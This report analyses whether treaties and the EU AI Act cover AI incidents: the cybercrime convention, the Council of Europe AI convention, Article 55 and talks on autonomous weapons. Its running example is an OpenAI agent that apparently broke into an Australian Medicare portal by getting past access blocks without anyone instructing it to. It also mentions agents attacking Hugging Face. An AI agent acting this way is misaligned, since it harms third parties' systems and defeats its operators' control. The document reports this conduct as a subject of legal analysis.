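Some parties have started to reason in the same way. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and their governments said they needed every available means of defence. Lithuania and Finland announced plans to produce mines again.

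The landmine treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice, but a party at war must wait until the war ends. Ukraine, which therefore could not leave, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Other parties objected that the text does not allow suspension.

The treaty has survived these departures. About 160 states remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the departures suggest that a norm does not always strengthen with age. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and it left 13 years after joining because Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, had invaded Ukraine.

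### Who could convene talks on autonomous weapons

After the weapons convention agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate" an instrument, Løvold concluded that states serious about AI weapons would have to go elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward* (2022) had already recommended moving the work to an independent process or one under the General Assembly, so that no single state could block it.

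The most likely conveners are the seven countries that proposed a treaty within the convention: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their timetable of 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, with a draft ready for that year's annual meeting. They could use much the same plan in another city. Austria also hosted a large conference on the subject in 2024, and Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone have hosted regional ones.

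None of them appears to have announced separate negotiations by early December 2026. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the Geneva result disappointing and promised to keep working for rules, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Her promise could mean a new process or two more years in the old one. The Red Cross also left the venue open, saying that states "must find a way to deliver" on the Assembly's call for negotiations, Anews reported.

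Fewer states support a treaty as the proposal becomes more specific. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 that want a legally binding one. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counts 76 that support moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Support for leaving Geneva is smaller still. Brazil's 2025 statement for 42 countries, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), offered negotiations "within the CCW", so a government that signed it could consistently decline an invitation to Vienna.

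Reto Wollenmann, a senior adviser in the Swiss foreign ministry, told the newspaper WOZ in *Killerroboter* (2026) that the Geneva talks are among the last on the laws of war in which the United States, China and Russia still work together. He thought this cooperation valuable in itself. Germany wanted a binding treaty before the November conference but told delegates there that it would accept less for the sake of consensus, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Regeln für Killerroboter*. A government that accepts less to keep every country in the talks is unlikely to be the first to leave them.

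The convention's new mandate, which runs to 2028, gives hesitant states another reason to wait. Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 had an easier case to make, because the convention's members had finished their work on mines and had refused to start negotiations on cluster munitions. Anyone convening a separate process in 2027 would have to persuade states to abandon talks that might still produce a protocol.

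One of two ways to stay closer to the UN is a conference under Article 8, which a majority of the convention's parties can call. Stop Killer Robots notes that it would be open to all states. The 70 parties on Human Rights Watch's list would be enough to call it, but Russia could still claim a veto there.

The General Assembly has a clearer voting rule. It could open negotiations as it did for the nuclear ban, and October's 163 votes would be more than enough. But opponents would fight hard over the mandate. When the Assembly agreed in 2024 to hold its first consultations on autonomous weapons, opponents got the consultations limited to two days, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*. Some of the 163 states might also vote for talks in principle but against talks that compete with those in Geneva.

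SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found some common ground between governments on autonomous weapons but said that progress needed more political will and leadership. That still seems right. The effort lacks a government willing to set a date for a treaty, as Canada did in 1996, and accept that some allies will be annoyed.

### A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel

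Such a treaty could be stricter than anything the weapons convention is likely to adopt. Its supporters could write in the Red Cross's two bans, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and restore the human check on targets that was removed from the September draft. The treaty would bind its parties whatever the United States and Russia did.

The treaty could also affect which weapons manufacturers build. Israel is a large exporter of drones, and American companies sell to most of Europe. If enough of their customers were parties, manufacturers might build human approval into every model instead of making a separate version. The effect would depend on which countries joined. Ireland and Panama buy few such weapons, while Germany and Poland buy many, and Poland is unlikely to join after the withdrawals from the landmine treaty. The parties could also ban the sale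 of components for prohibited systems, but many of these are ordinary cameras and chips with civilian uses.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than mines were. Investigators can photograph a mine in the ground and often tell who made it, but a wrecked drone may not reveal whether a person approved its last attack. Accounts of current practice already conflict. WGCU reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, while Stop Killer Robots says that autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield in Ukraine. Some of that disagreement is about definitions, which a treaty could settle for its parties, but much of the evidence would remain in military computers.

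The military stakes are higher too. American generals could give up most mines because they had other ways to defend ground, but they expect autonomy to matter more each year, especially where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The current American government also cares less about legal disapproval than its predecessors. The weekend before the Geneva talks opened, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", according to WGCU.

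For the three absent states, the treaty would probably resemble the nuclear ban more than the landmine treaty, at least in its first years. It would not stop Russia from using autonomous weapons in Ukraine or give Ukraine much reason to join. But it would create a finished text that a later American government could accept, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty. It might also harden the opposition of states that had no part in writing it, although those states are already very unwilling to accept binding rules in Geneva.

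### What willing states could do about incident reports

The incident-reporting rule suits this method better than a weapons ban in one respect, because a party gains from it even if its rivals stay out. A warning from one party can help another repair its systems, and sending it doesn't weaken anyone's army. A group of states could adopt the rule by vote and bring it into force after, say, 20 ratifications.

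As worded, though, the duty covers only developers on each party's territory, so a treaty without the United States would not have covered the Medicare breach. The parties could partly fix this by extending the duty to any developer that sells in their markets. Australia alone has limited leverage over OpenAI, but it would have a great deal if it acted with Canada, Japan, Britain and the European Union. Together they could require the company to report serious incidents anywhere as a condition of doing business, and require the first government that received a report to warn the affected state within 72 hours.

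The US government would probably call this foreign regulation of American companies and might threaten tariffs, which would deter some governments from joining. The treaty would also not constrain developers that served only their home market, or military laboratories that sold nothing.

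## The UN cybercrime convention and the talks on state cyber conduct

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a treaty that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, five years after a closely divided vote to start negotiations. It requires governments to outlaw hacking and related crimes and to help each other investigate them. The UN's talks on how states themselves behave in cyberspace have lasted much longer but have produced only political commitments.

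### From a divided vote to an agreed text

Russia proposed a UN cybercrime treaty because it disliked the existing Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, completed that convention in 2001. Russia helped negotiate it but never signed. It objected to a provision that it said weakened a state's control over evidence on its own territory, according to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026). In 2017 Russia sent the UN General Assembly its own draft treaty.

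On 27 December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to set up a committee to negotiate the convention, according to Schjolberg's *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime*. About 30 states abstained, and well under half of the UN's members voted for the talks. The United States and its allies opposed the talks but then took part to influence the text.

In May 2021 the Assembly directed the committee to seek consensus. If the committee's officers found that every effort at consensus had failed, two-thirds of the states present and voting could decide.

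The committee used that fallback on 8 August 2024, after the chair proposed approving the draft by consensus and Iran objected to several provisions. One objection could have stopped the text in the Geneva weapons convention, but here the officers declared consensus exhausted, and Iran asked for votes on seven deletions. Three would have removed general human-rights protections, and four would have changed the offences on child abuse material and intimate images, mostly by widening them. Russia sided with Iran on all seven. All seven failed, the closest by 51 votes to 94, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024). The committee then approved the whole text without a vote, and the Assembly did the same on 24 December, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*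 (2024).

Russia got the treaty it sought, but not the contents it wanted. Its early draft covered "extremist" activity and data that misleads users, while the adopted text largely follows the Budapest Convention. Pavlova and colleagues attribute the late agreement more to tired delegations than to real consensus. They are not neutral, since the group includes Painter, once the chief American cyber diplomat, and Ashton-Hart, who represented technology companies at the talks. However, the seven votes on the day of approval support their view.

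### What the parties must do

The convention requires each party to criminalize a list of acts under its own law. Articles 7 to 17 cover breaking into computer systems, intercepting data, damaging data or systems, supplying hacking tools, computer forgery and fraud, child abuse material, grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds. The European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the convention's final text.

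Parties must also give their police certain powers over electronic evidence. The authorities must be able to order anyone who holds data to preserve it for up to 90 days, and then to hand it over. They must be able to search computers, record in real time who is communicating with whom, and, for serious offences, intercept the content.

Each party also names a 24-hour contact point. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) explains that foreign police can use it to have data preserved while their formal request is processed. Parties must share electronic evidence of the listed crimes and of any other "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

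### How it applies to AI agents

If a man has an AI agent break into a hospital network in another country, Article 7 of the convention covers him, because he has intentionally gained access without right and the agent is a tool like any other hacking program. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the convention is technologically neutral and that using AI does not turn an old crime into a new one. Police in the hospital's country could ask the contact point in the developer's country to have the agent's logs preserved, then request them formally.

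The developer would normally have committed no offence. Article 11 covers programs only if they are "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking and the supplier intends them for that use, and a general-purpose model meets neither condition.

The evidence-sharing works only between parties, however, and much of the evidence would be in the United States, which has not joined. Police would have to use other channels, such as the Budapest Convention. It had 82 parties, including the United States, in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

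The Medicare breach is much harder to fit into the convention. Article 7 applies only to access "committed intentionally", and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in. An agent cannot be a defendant. Article 18 makes companies liable, but only for taking part in one of the listed offences. If nobody had the necessary intent, there may have been no offence for the company to take part in.

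National law could still change the outcome, because the convention leaves the exact description of each offence to the parties. In some legal systems, foreseeing a likely result and accepting it counts as intent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a prosecutor could argue that a developer who runs similar agents without safeguards has accepted the risk of another break-in. That argument would be weak for the Medicare breach, which happened three weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

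A party can also narrow the offence. Azerbaijan has limited it to people who get past security measures with intent to obtain data or other dishonest intent, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The Medicare agent got past access blocks, but a prosecutor in Azerbaijan would still have to find a person with the required intent.

Australia's possible new offence of failing to prevent such conduct would go further than the convention requires. Other parties would have to help with evidence only if the offence carried at least four years in prison, and they could still refuse if the conduct was not a crime under their own law.

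### The human-rights objections

Human-rights groups objected that the convention requires surveillance powers of every party, including governments that already abuse them. Each government also decides which crimes carry four years in prison, so one that punishes insults to its president with a five-year sentence could ask another country for a critic's messages. Security researchers worried too, because entering a system without permission, even to find and report a flaw, may be an offence under Article 7.

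The negotiators answered with three main safeguards. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Article 24 requires police powers to be proportionate and lists protections such as independent review and a right to a remedy. Article 40 lets a state refuse help if it has good reason to think a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Iran tried to delete these provisions. Only 11 states voted against Article 24, but 25 states, including China, India and Russia, voted to remove the ground for refusal in Article 40.

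The right to refuse a request should protect people fairly well when their data is in a country whose officials and courts examine each one. It protects them less when two repressive governments cooperate, since neither has much reason to refuse. It also does little for people whose own government is watching them. Article 24 leaves the details of safeguards to domestic law and requires independent review only "as appropriate".

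### Many signatures, few ratifications

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states signed (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). Soon afterwards the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, predicted that the 40 ratifications needed for it to enter into force "should not take long". Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that by 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatures but only three ratifications.

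The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and all of them opted out of the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua's parliament has since approved the convention unanimously, according to ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026). Nicaragua should be next once its government deposits the ratification.

The United States voted against all seven deletions Iran proposed but did not sign the convention in Hanoi. The State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it "continues to review the treaty". Pavlova and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to sign, let alone ratify.

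Russia and China both signed the convention on the first day. Russia's government planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*. China has not ratified it. The EU signed in its own name, and 18 of its 27 members have signed separately. The European Commission proposed in July 2025 that the EU join fully, but neither the EU nor any member state has ratified the convention.

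The future parties have also not agreed how their conference will work. In January 2026 the negotiating committee deadlocked over whether companies, researchers and campaigners could attend its meetings. Russia and the African states wanted strict vetting, while the EU, Japan and Colombia wanted more open access, according to Ian Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative.

### Eleven norms for states

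The talks on state conduct began in 1998, when Russia first proposed a treaty on information security. The UN General Assembly instead set up a series of small expert groups that worked by consensus. The group that reported in 2013 agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. Its successor, whose 20 members included China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015.

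Three of the norms ask states to hold back. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, damage another country's critical infrastructure, or attack its computer emergency teams. The other eight ask them to

- cooperate to make cyberspace more stable
- consider all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident
- exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists
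- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond when another state asks for help against an attack
- keep supply chains secure
- report software flaws responsibly and share the fixes.

The Assembly called on all its members to follow the norms, but the norms create no legal duty of their own. A few overlap with existing law. For example, the norm on territory closely resembles the Corfu Channel rule.

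In 2019 the talks moved to a working group that was open to every UN member and also worked by consensus. It ended in July 2025 after two terms. Its most practical result was a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. More than 100 states have joined the directory. The group's final report left out a paragraph on states' responsibility for hackers who act on their behalf from their territory because China demanded its removal, according to Pavlova and colleagues.

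A permanent forum called the Global Mechanism has replaced the working group. It held its first meeting in March 2026 and elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair for 2026 and 2027, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Russia wants AI-assisted cyberattacks discussed there. The forum can discuss whether states need binding rules, but any single state can block a recommendation to negotiate such rules.

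### Why only the duties about criminals became a treaty

The cybercrime convention targets people whom governments want to catch. Developing countries also supported it because they hoped for training and easier access to evidence held abroad. A treaty on state conduct would restrict governments' own armies and intelligence services. According to Pavlova and colleagues, the major cyber powers, including those that call for binding rules, have little interest in such limits. China's treatment of the paragraph on proxies supports this.

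The cybercrime negotiators also had a model that police had used for two decades, and nothing similar exists for state conduct. Western governments argue that existing law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, already covers cyber operations, and that a new treaty could call this into question. They also doubt that Russia and China would comply. Breaches would be hard to prove, because a victim can rarely show in public which government ordered an attack.

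The voting rules were probably less important than these differences. The two-thirds fallback stopped Iran from blocking the crime convention, but the Assembly could also open talks on state conduct by majority vote. Russia circulated a draft treaty in 2023 but has not yet asked the Assembly to open those talks. Pavlova and colleagues think Russia could win such a vote. It would then risk getting a treaty that the United States does not join, and the United States is the country whose cyber operations Russia most wants to restrain.

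### Whether the incident-reporting rule could follow the same path

The incident-reporting rule is more like the crime convention than a treaty on state conduct. It would require governments to regulate private developers, and every government could benefit from the warnings. States would have a duty to warn, but the rule would not restrict their armed forces if the treaty exempted military and intelligence systems.

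A protocol to the UN cybercrime convention could produce binding rules on AI security. The UN General Assembly has told the committee to negotiate one "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences", so it could include other duties too. A session is due in January 2027. According to Anjum and Abdalla, Britain wants the drafters to show that neither the convention nor other international rules cover a problem before adding anything to address it. The Medicare breach would be a good example of a problem that existing rules don't cover.

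But governments have mostly proposed something else. Russia's draft covers many subjects, including extremism and the criminal use of AI. China wants to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and to make some service providers liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*, the United States calls any protocol talks premature. The convention also needs 60 parties before their conference can consider adopting a protocol, and only parties to the convention could join the protocol.

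A separate treaty under the General Assembly would avoid the 60-party threshold. The history of the cybercrime convention gives some idea of how long such a treaty might take.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly votes to start talks | 27 December 2019 | |
| Assembly sets the committee's voting rule | 26 May 2021 | 17 months |
| First negotiating session opens | 28 February 2022 | 9 months |
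| Committee approves the text | 8 August 2024 | 29 months |
| Assembly adopts it | 24 December 2024 | 4½ months |
| Signing in Hanoi | 25 October 2025 | 10 months |
| Third ratification | 17 April 2026 | 6 months |
| Entry into force | 90 days after the 40th ratification | Not reached |

At that pace, a vote in December 2027 to start talks on AI incidents would lead to an adopted text in December 2032, and that text would not yet bind anyone. Negotiators could work faster on a narrow rule than on the crime convention's 68 articles, and the pandemic caused some of that convention's early delay. But they would have no model like the Budapest Convention to work from, and parliaments might not ratify a shorter text any sooner.

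## The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

The Council of Europe, which completed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001, also produced the first binding treaty devoted to AI. Governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty leaves out defence, lets each party exempt national security, and has not entered into force. The European Union, a separate organisation, has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, but the reports go only to European authorities.

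### A treaty with one ratification

The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). Sixty-eight representatives of companies and civil society took part as observers. China and Russia did not take part. Russia, which did the most to obstruct the Geneva weapons talks, had been expelled from the Council of Europe in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

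Under Article 30, the convention enters into force just over three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories but only one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even with four more ratifications the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

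The EU is joining on behalf of its 27 members, so none of them has signed separately. The three ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, which have all signed. The United States signed under President Biden, but its present government is unlikely to ratify, given what it has told the UN about international control of AI. Australia helped write the convention but has not signed it.

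### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3 sets the convention's scope, and some of its exclusions are stronger than others. It excludes national defence entirely, so the convention does not apply to autonomous weapons. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The national-security exclusion is optional. In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Under the explanatory report, the exclusion is fairly narrow. A system with both security and other uses stays covered for the other uses, and ordinary police work stays covered unless national security is at stake. But each government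 decides for itself whether national security is at stake, and the convention has no court to correct that decision.

ECNL (2023), a European group that works on civil-society law, had urged the negotiators either to leave out any mention of national security or to limit any exception for it. It pointed out that the non-European states in the talks were not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which limits what European governments may do in the name of security. SecurityWeek objected that a government can call almost anything a matter of national security when international tensions are high. Both criticisms seem fair for frontier models, which governments increasingly treat as strategic assets.

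The research exemption covers systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that tests an agent connected to the open internet might well lose the exemption, since the agent could access someone's medical records.

Companies build nearly all frontier models, so the convention's rule on private companies matters most for AI security. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says can be voluntary. A government could therefore comply by encouraging its developers to make promises. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*,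 Stoyanova attributes this treatment of public bodies and private companies partly to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty.

Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's duties to companies or take other measures. Norway and the EU chose to apply the duties, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Article 34 forbids nearly all reservations, but states have little need for them because they already have this choice and the security exclusion.

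### What remains for AI security

The convention covers a security risk only if it threatens human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many security risks do. For example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens the right to life. In Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), a case about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights held that when states know about a dangerous activity, they must take practical steps to protect people from it. The theft of a model is harder to bring under the convention, because the harm depends on what the thief does with it.

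Article 12 of the convention requires parties to promote reliable AI "as appropriate", with measures that could include security requirements. Under Article 16, they must adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must assess whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Article 26 requires independent oversight. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes this as an obligatory monitoring mechanism, but each party appoints its own monitor, and parties settle disputes by negotiation.

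A party that did very little could probably argue that it had complied with these duties, though one that did nothing would breach them. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, as saying that the wording of the obligations is "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they may not be enforceable, and she is largely right about AI security.

Article 25 comes closest to the incident-reporting rule. Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty covers risks that arise in research or in private companies, and the research exemption does not affect it. If Australia and the United States were both parties, Australia could argue that an agent's break-in at a health portal was the kind of event that parties should share. The United States could reply that the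 agent had reached no patient records, and that "as appropriate" let it decide when to share. Both arguments would be reasonable, so the clause could not guarantee a warning within 72 hours or even within a month.

### What a protocol could add

The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. Amending the convention itself would be difficult, because every party has to accept an amendment, and the drafters intended amendments mainly for small procedural changes. A separate protocol would bind only the parties that accepted it. The Budapest Convention already has two such protocols. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, can open a new treaty for signature if two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members are in favour, so no single government could block it.

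Such a protocol could turn Article 25's provision on exchanging information into the incident-reporting rule. It would drop the words "as appropriate", set the 72-hour deadline, and require each party to pass laws that bind developers instead of relying on voluntary measures. It could also narrow the national-security exclusion, since the European Court of Human Rights already reviews secret surveillance. Military systems would be much harder to include because the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence.

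The main weakness of a protocol would be its membership. If Britain and the EU joined, it would cover Google DeepMind's work in London and the French developer Mistral, but not OpenAI or Anthropic in California. No government seems to have proposed one, and governments that have been slow to ratify a flexible convention have little reason to adopt a stricter protocol quickly.

### How the EU can bind companies directly

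Unlike a treaty, the AI Act of 2024 places duties directly on companies. It is an EU regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The members gave the EU power to make such laws for its single market when they ratified its founding treaties. The European Parliament and the member governments pass these laws together. The governments usually decide by a qualified majority, which means at least 55 per cent of the states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A government that loses the vote is still bound by the law, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to the EU's Court of Justice if it doesn't comply.

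EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the Act applies to anyone who puts AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. OpenAI, a US company, therefore has duties under the Act, even though the United States has not accepted any duties under it.

The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. Article 2(3) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that lawmakers considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. But the Council of Europe's convention also excludes defence, and the parties to the Geneva weapons convention could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

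The word "exclusively" limits the exception, so if a company sells the same system to an army and a hospital, the Act still covers the hospital's use. Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover, and that a future ruling could narrow the exception. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law applied when governments made telecoms companies hand over or keep data for national security. It could apply similar reasoning to private AI suppliers.

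### Article 55 and the power to enforce it

The Act's strictest duties for developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as risk that is specific to the most capable models and could affect public health, safety, security or society on a large scale. The European Commission's examples include models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, a threshold now under review, according to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

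Article 55 requires the developers of these models to

- evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible fixes
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment it runs on.

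For companies that sell in Europe, Article 55 therefore fills much of the gap that existing treaties leave.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, request access to a model's source code, and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the ceilings. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

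### The Act's incident duty and the incident-reporting rule

| Point | Incident-reporting rule | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Every state, which must then legislate for developers | Companies with systemic-risk models on the EU market |
| What counts as serious | Still to be defined | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights law |
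| Deadline | 72 hours for the warning to affected states | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | The developer's government, then affected states | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Models still in research | Covered | Mostly excluded until release |
| Military developers | Covered, unless a state enters a reservation | Excluded if the system is exclusively military |
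| Penalty | A legal claim by the injured state | A fine on the company |

The Act sets no number of days for reporting, but a code of practice published in July 2025 does. Developers may rely on such a code to show that they comply, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement. Compared with the incident-reporting rule, a warning could therefore arrive two days later for a stolen model and a day earlier for a failing power grid.

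OpenAI's 29-day delay over the Medicare breach was longer than any of these deadlines. But Article 55 probably did not require a report.

The agent was internal, but that alone would not have excused OpenAI. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. If the agent ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, however, the company could point to the Act's separate exclusion for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as described in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

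The harm was also too slight to fit the definition easily. Nobody was hurt, the portal kept working, and the definition protects only rights under EU law. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches might have covered the intrusion, though OpenAI could have argued that it was not serious.

Even a prompt report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which the Act does not require to tell Australia. Under Article 78, the Commission may, but does not have to, share confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. The Commission could make such an arrangement with Australia far more quickly than states could complete a treaty. If the Commission then chose to share them, Australia would learn of incidents that companies had to report in Europe.

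### How far European rules spread through the market

The Council of Europe's convention is too flexible to support the claim by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, that "Europe's AI Act is going global". She wrote this after the first governments signed the convention, according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. But European rules can also spread without a treaty, through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product. Other governments may then copy rules that their companies already follow.

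Companies' responses to the code of practice give this claim some support. More than two dozen companies had signed by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in another way.

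Several of these companies were already testing models for dangerous abilities and had published their own safety policies before the code existed, so their signatures are weak evidence that Europe changed their behavior. The clearer change is that a regulator can now ask them for proof.

Bradford argued that the effect depends on whether a company can split its product between markets. Article 55's duties differ in this respect. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world and keeps its files under one security system, so if Europe makes it test the model or guard the files better, Australians benefit too. Reporting is easy to split, because a company can send a full account to the AI Office and nothing to the Australian government. OpenAI had signed the code almost a year before the Medicare breach, but Australia still had to wait to be told about it.

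A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In April 2025, Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models did not let people or companies based in the EU use the models, although they could use products that others had built on them. If a frontier developer did the same with its most dangerous system, the Act might not apply, even though the system could still attack a European network from abroad.

Other governments have borrowed from Europe selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also places extra duties on large models and high-impact uses, but its highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Japan's law of May 2025 has no penalties. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It resembles the European code, but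 California's legislators had been working on rules for frontier models since early 2024, before the code existed, so Europe was not the law's main source. None of these laws requires a warning to an affected foreign state.

The US government has opposed European technology rules. In April 2025, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies, and in December his trade office named European companies that could face retaliatory restrictions. The later threats were mainly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, but a large fine under Article 55 would probably provoke a similar reaction.

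The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of July 2026, has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. American pressure was one cause. Another was a request in July 2025 from the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, for a two-year pause. The law kept the duties in Article 55 and the fines for breaching them, which suggests that the EU still values them. It is uncertain whether the EU will enforce them against an American developer, since the Commission would have to weigh each fine against the risk of tariffs.

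## Technical agencies: nuclear inspection, aviation rules and proposals for an AI body

The EU can bind members to laws they voted against because all members accepted that procedure by treaty. Some global agencies have a narrower version of this power. Governments have let them inspect nuclear plants, set standards for airlines and change the rules on reporting disease outbreaks, without a new treaty each time. None has a general mandate over AI, but most proposals for an AI agency borrow from them.

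### How nuclear inspection became a duty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 under a treaty called its statute. A country does not have to accept inspection when it joins. The statute lets the agency apply safeguards (checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use) if a country asks for them, agrees to them in another arrangement, or receives nuclear help through the agency.

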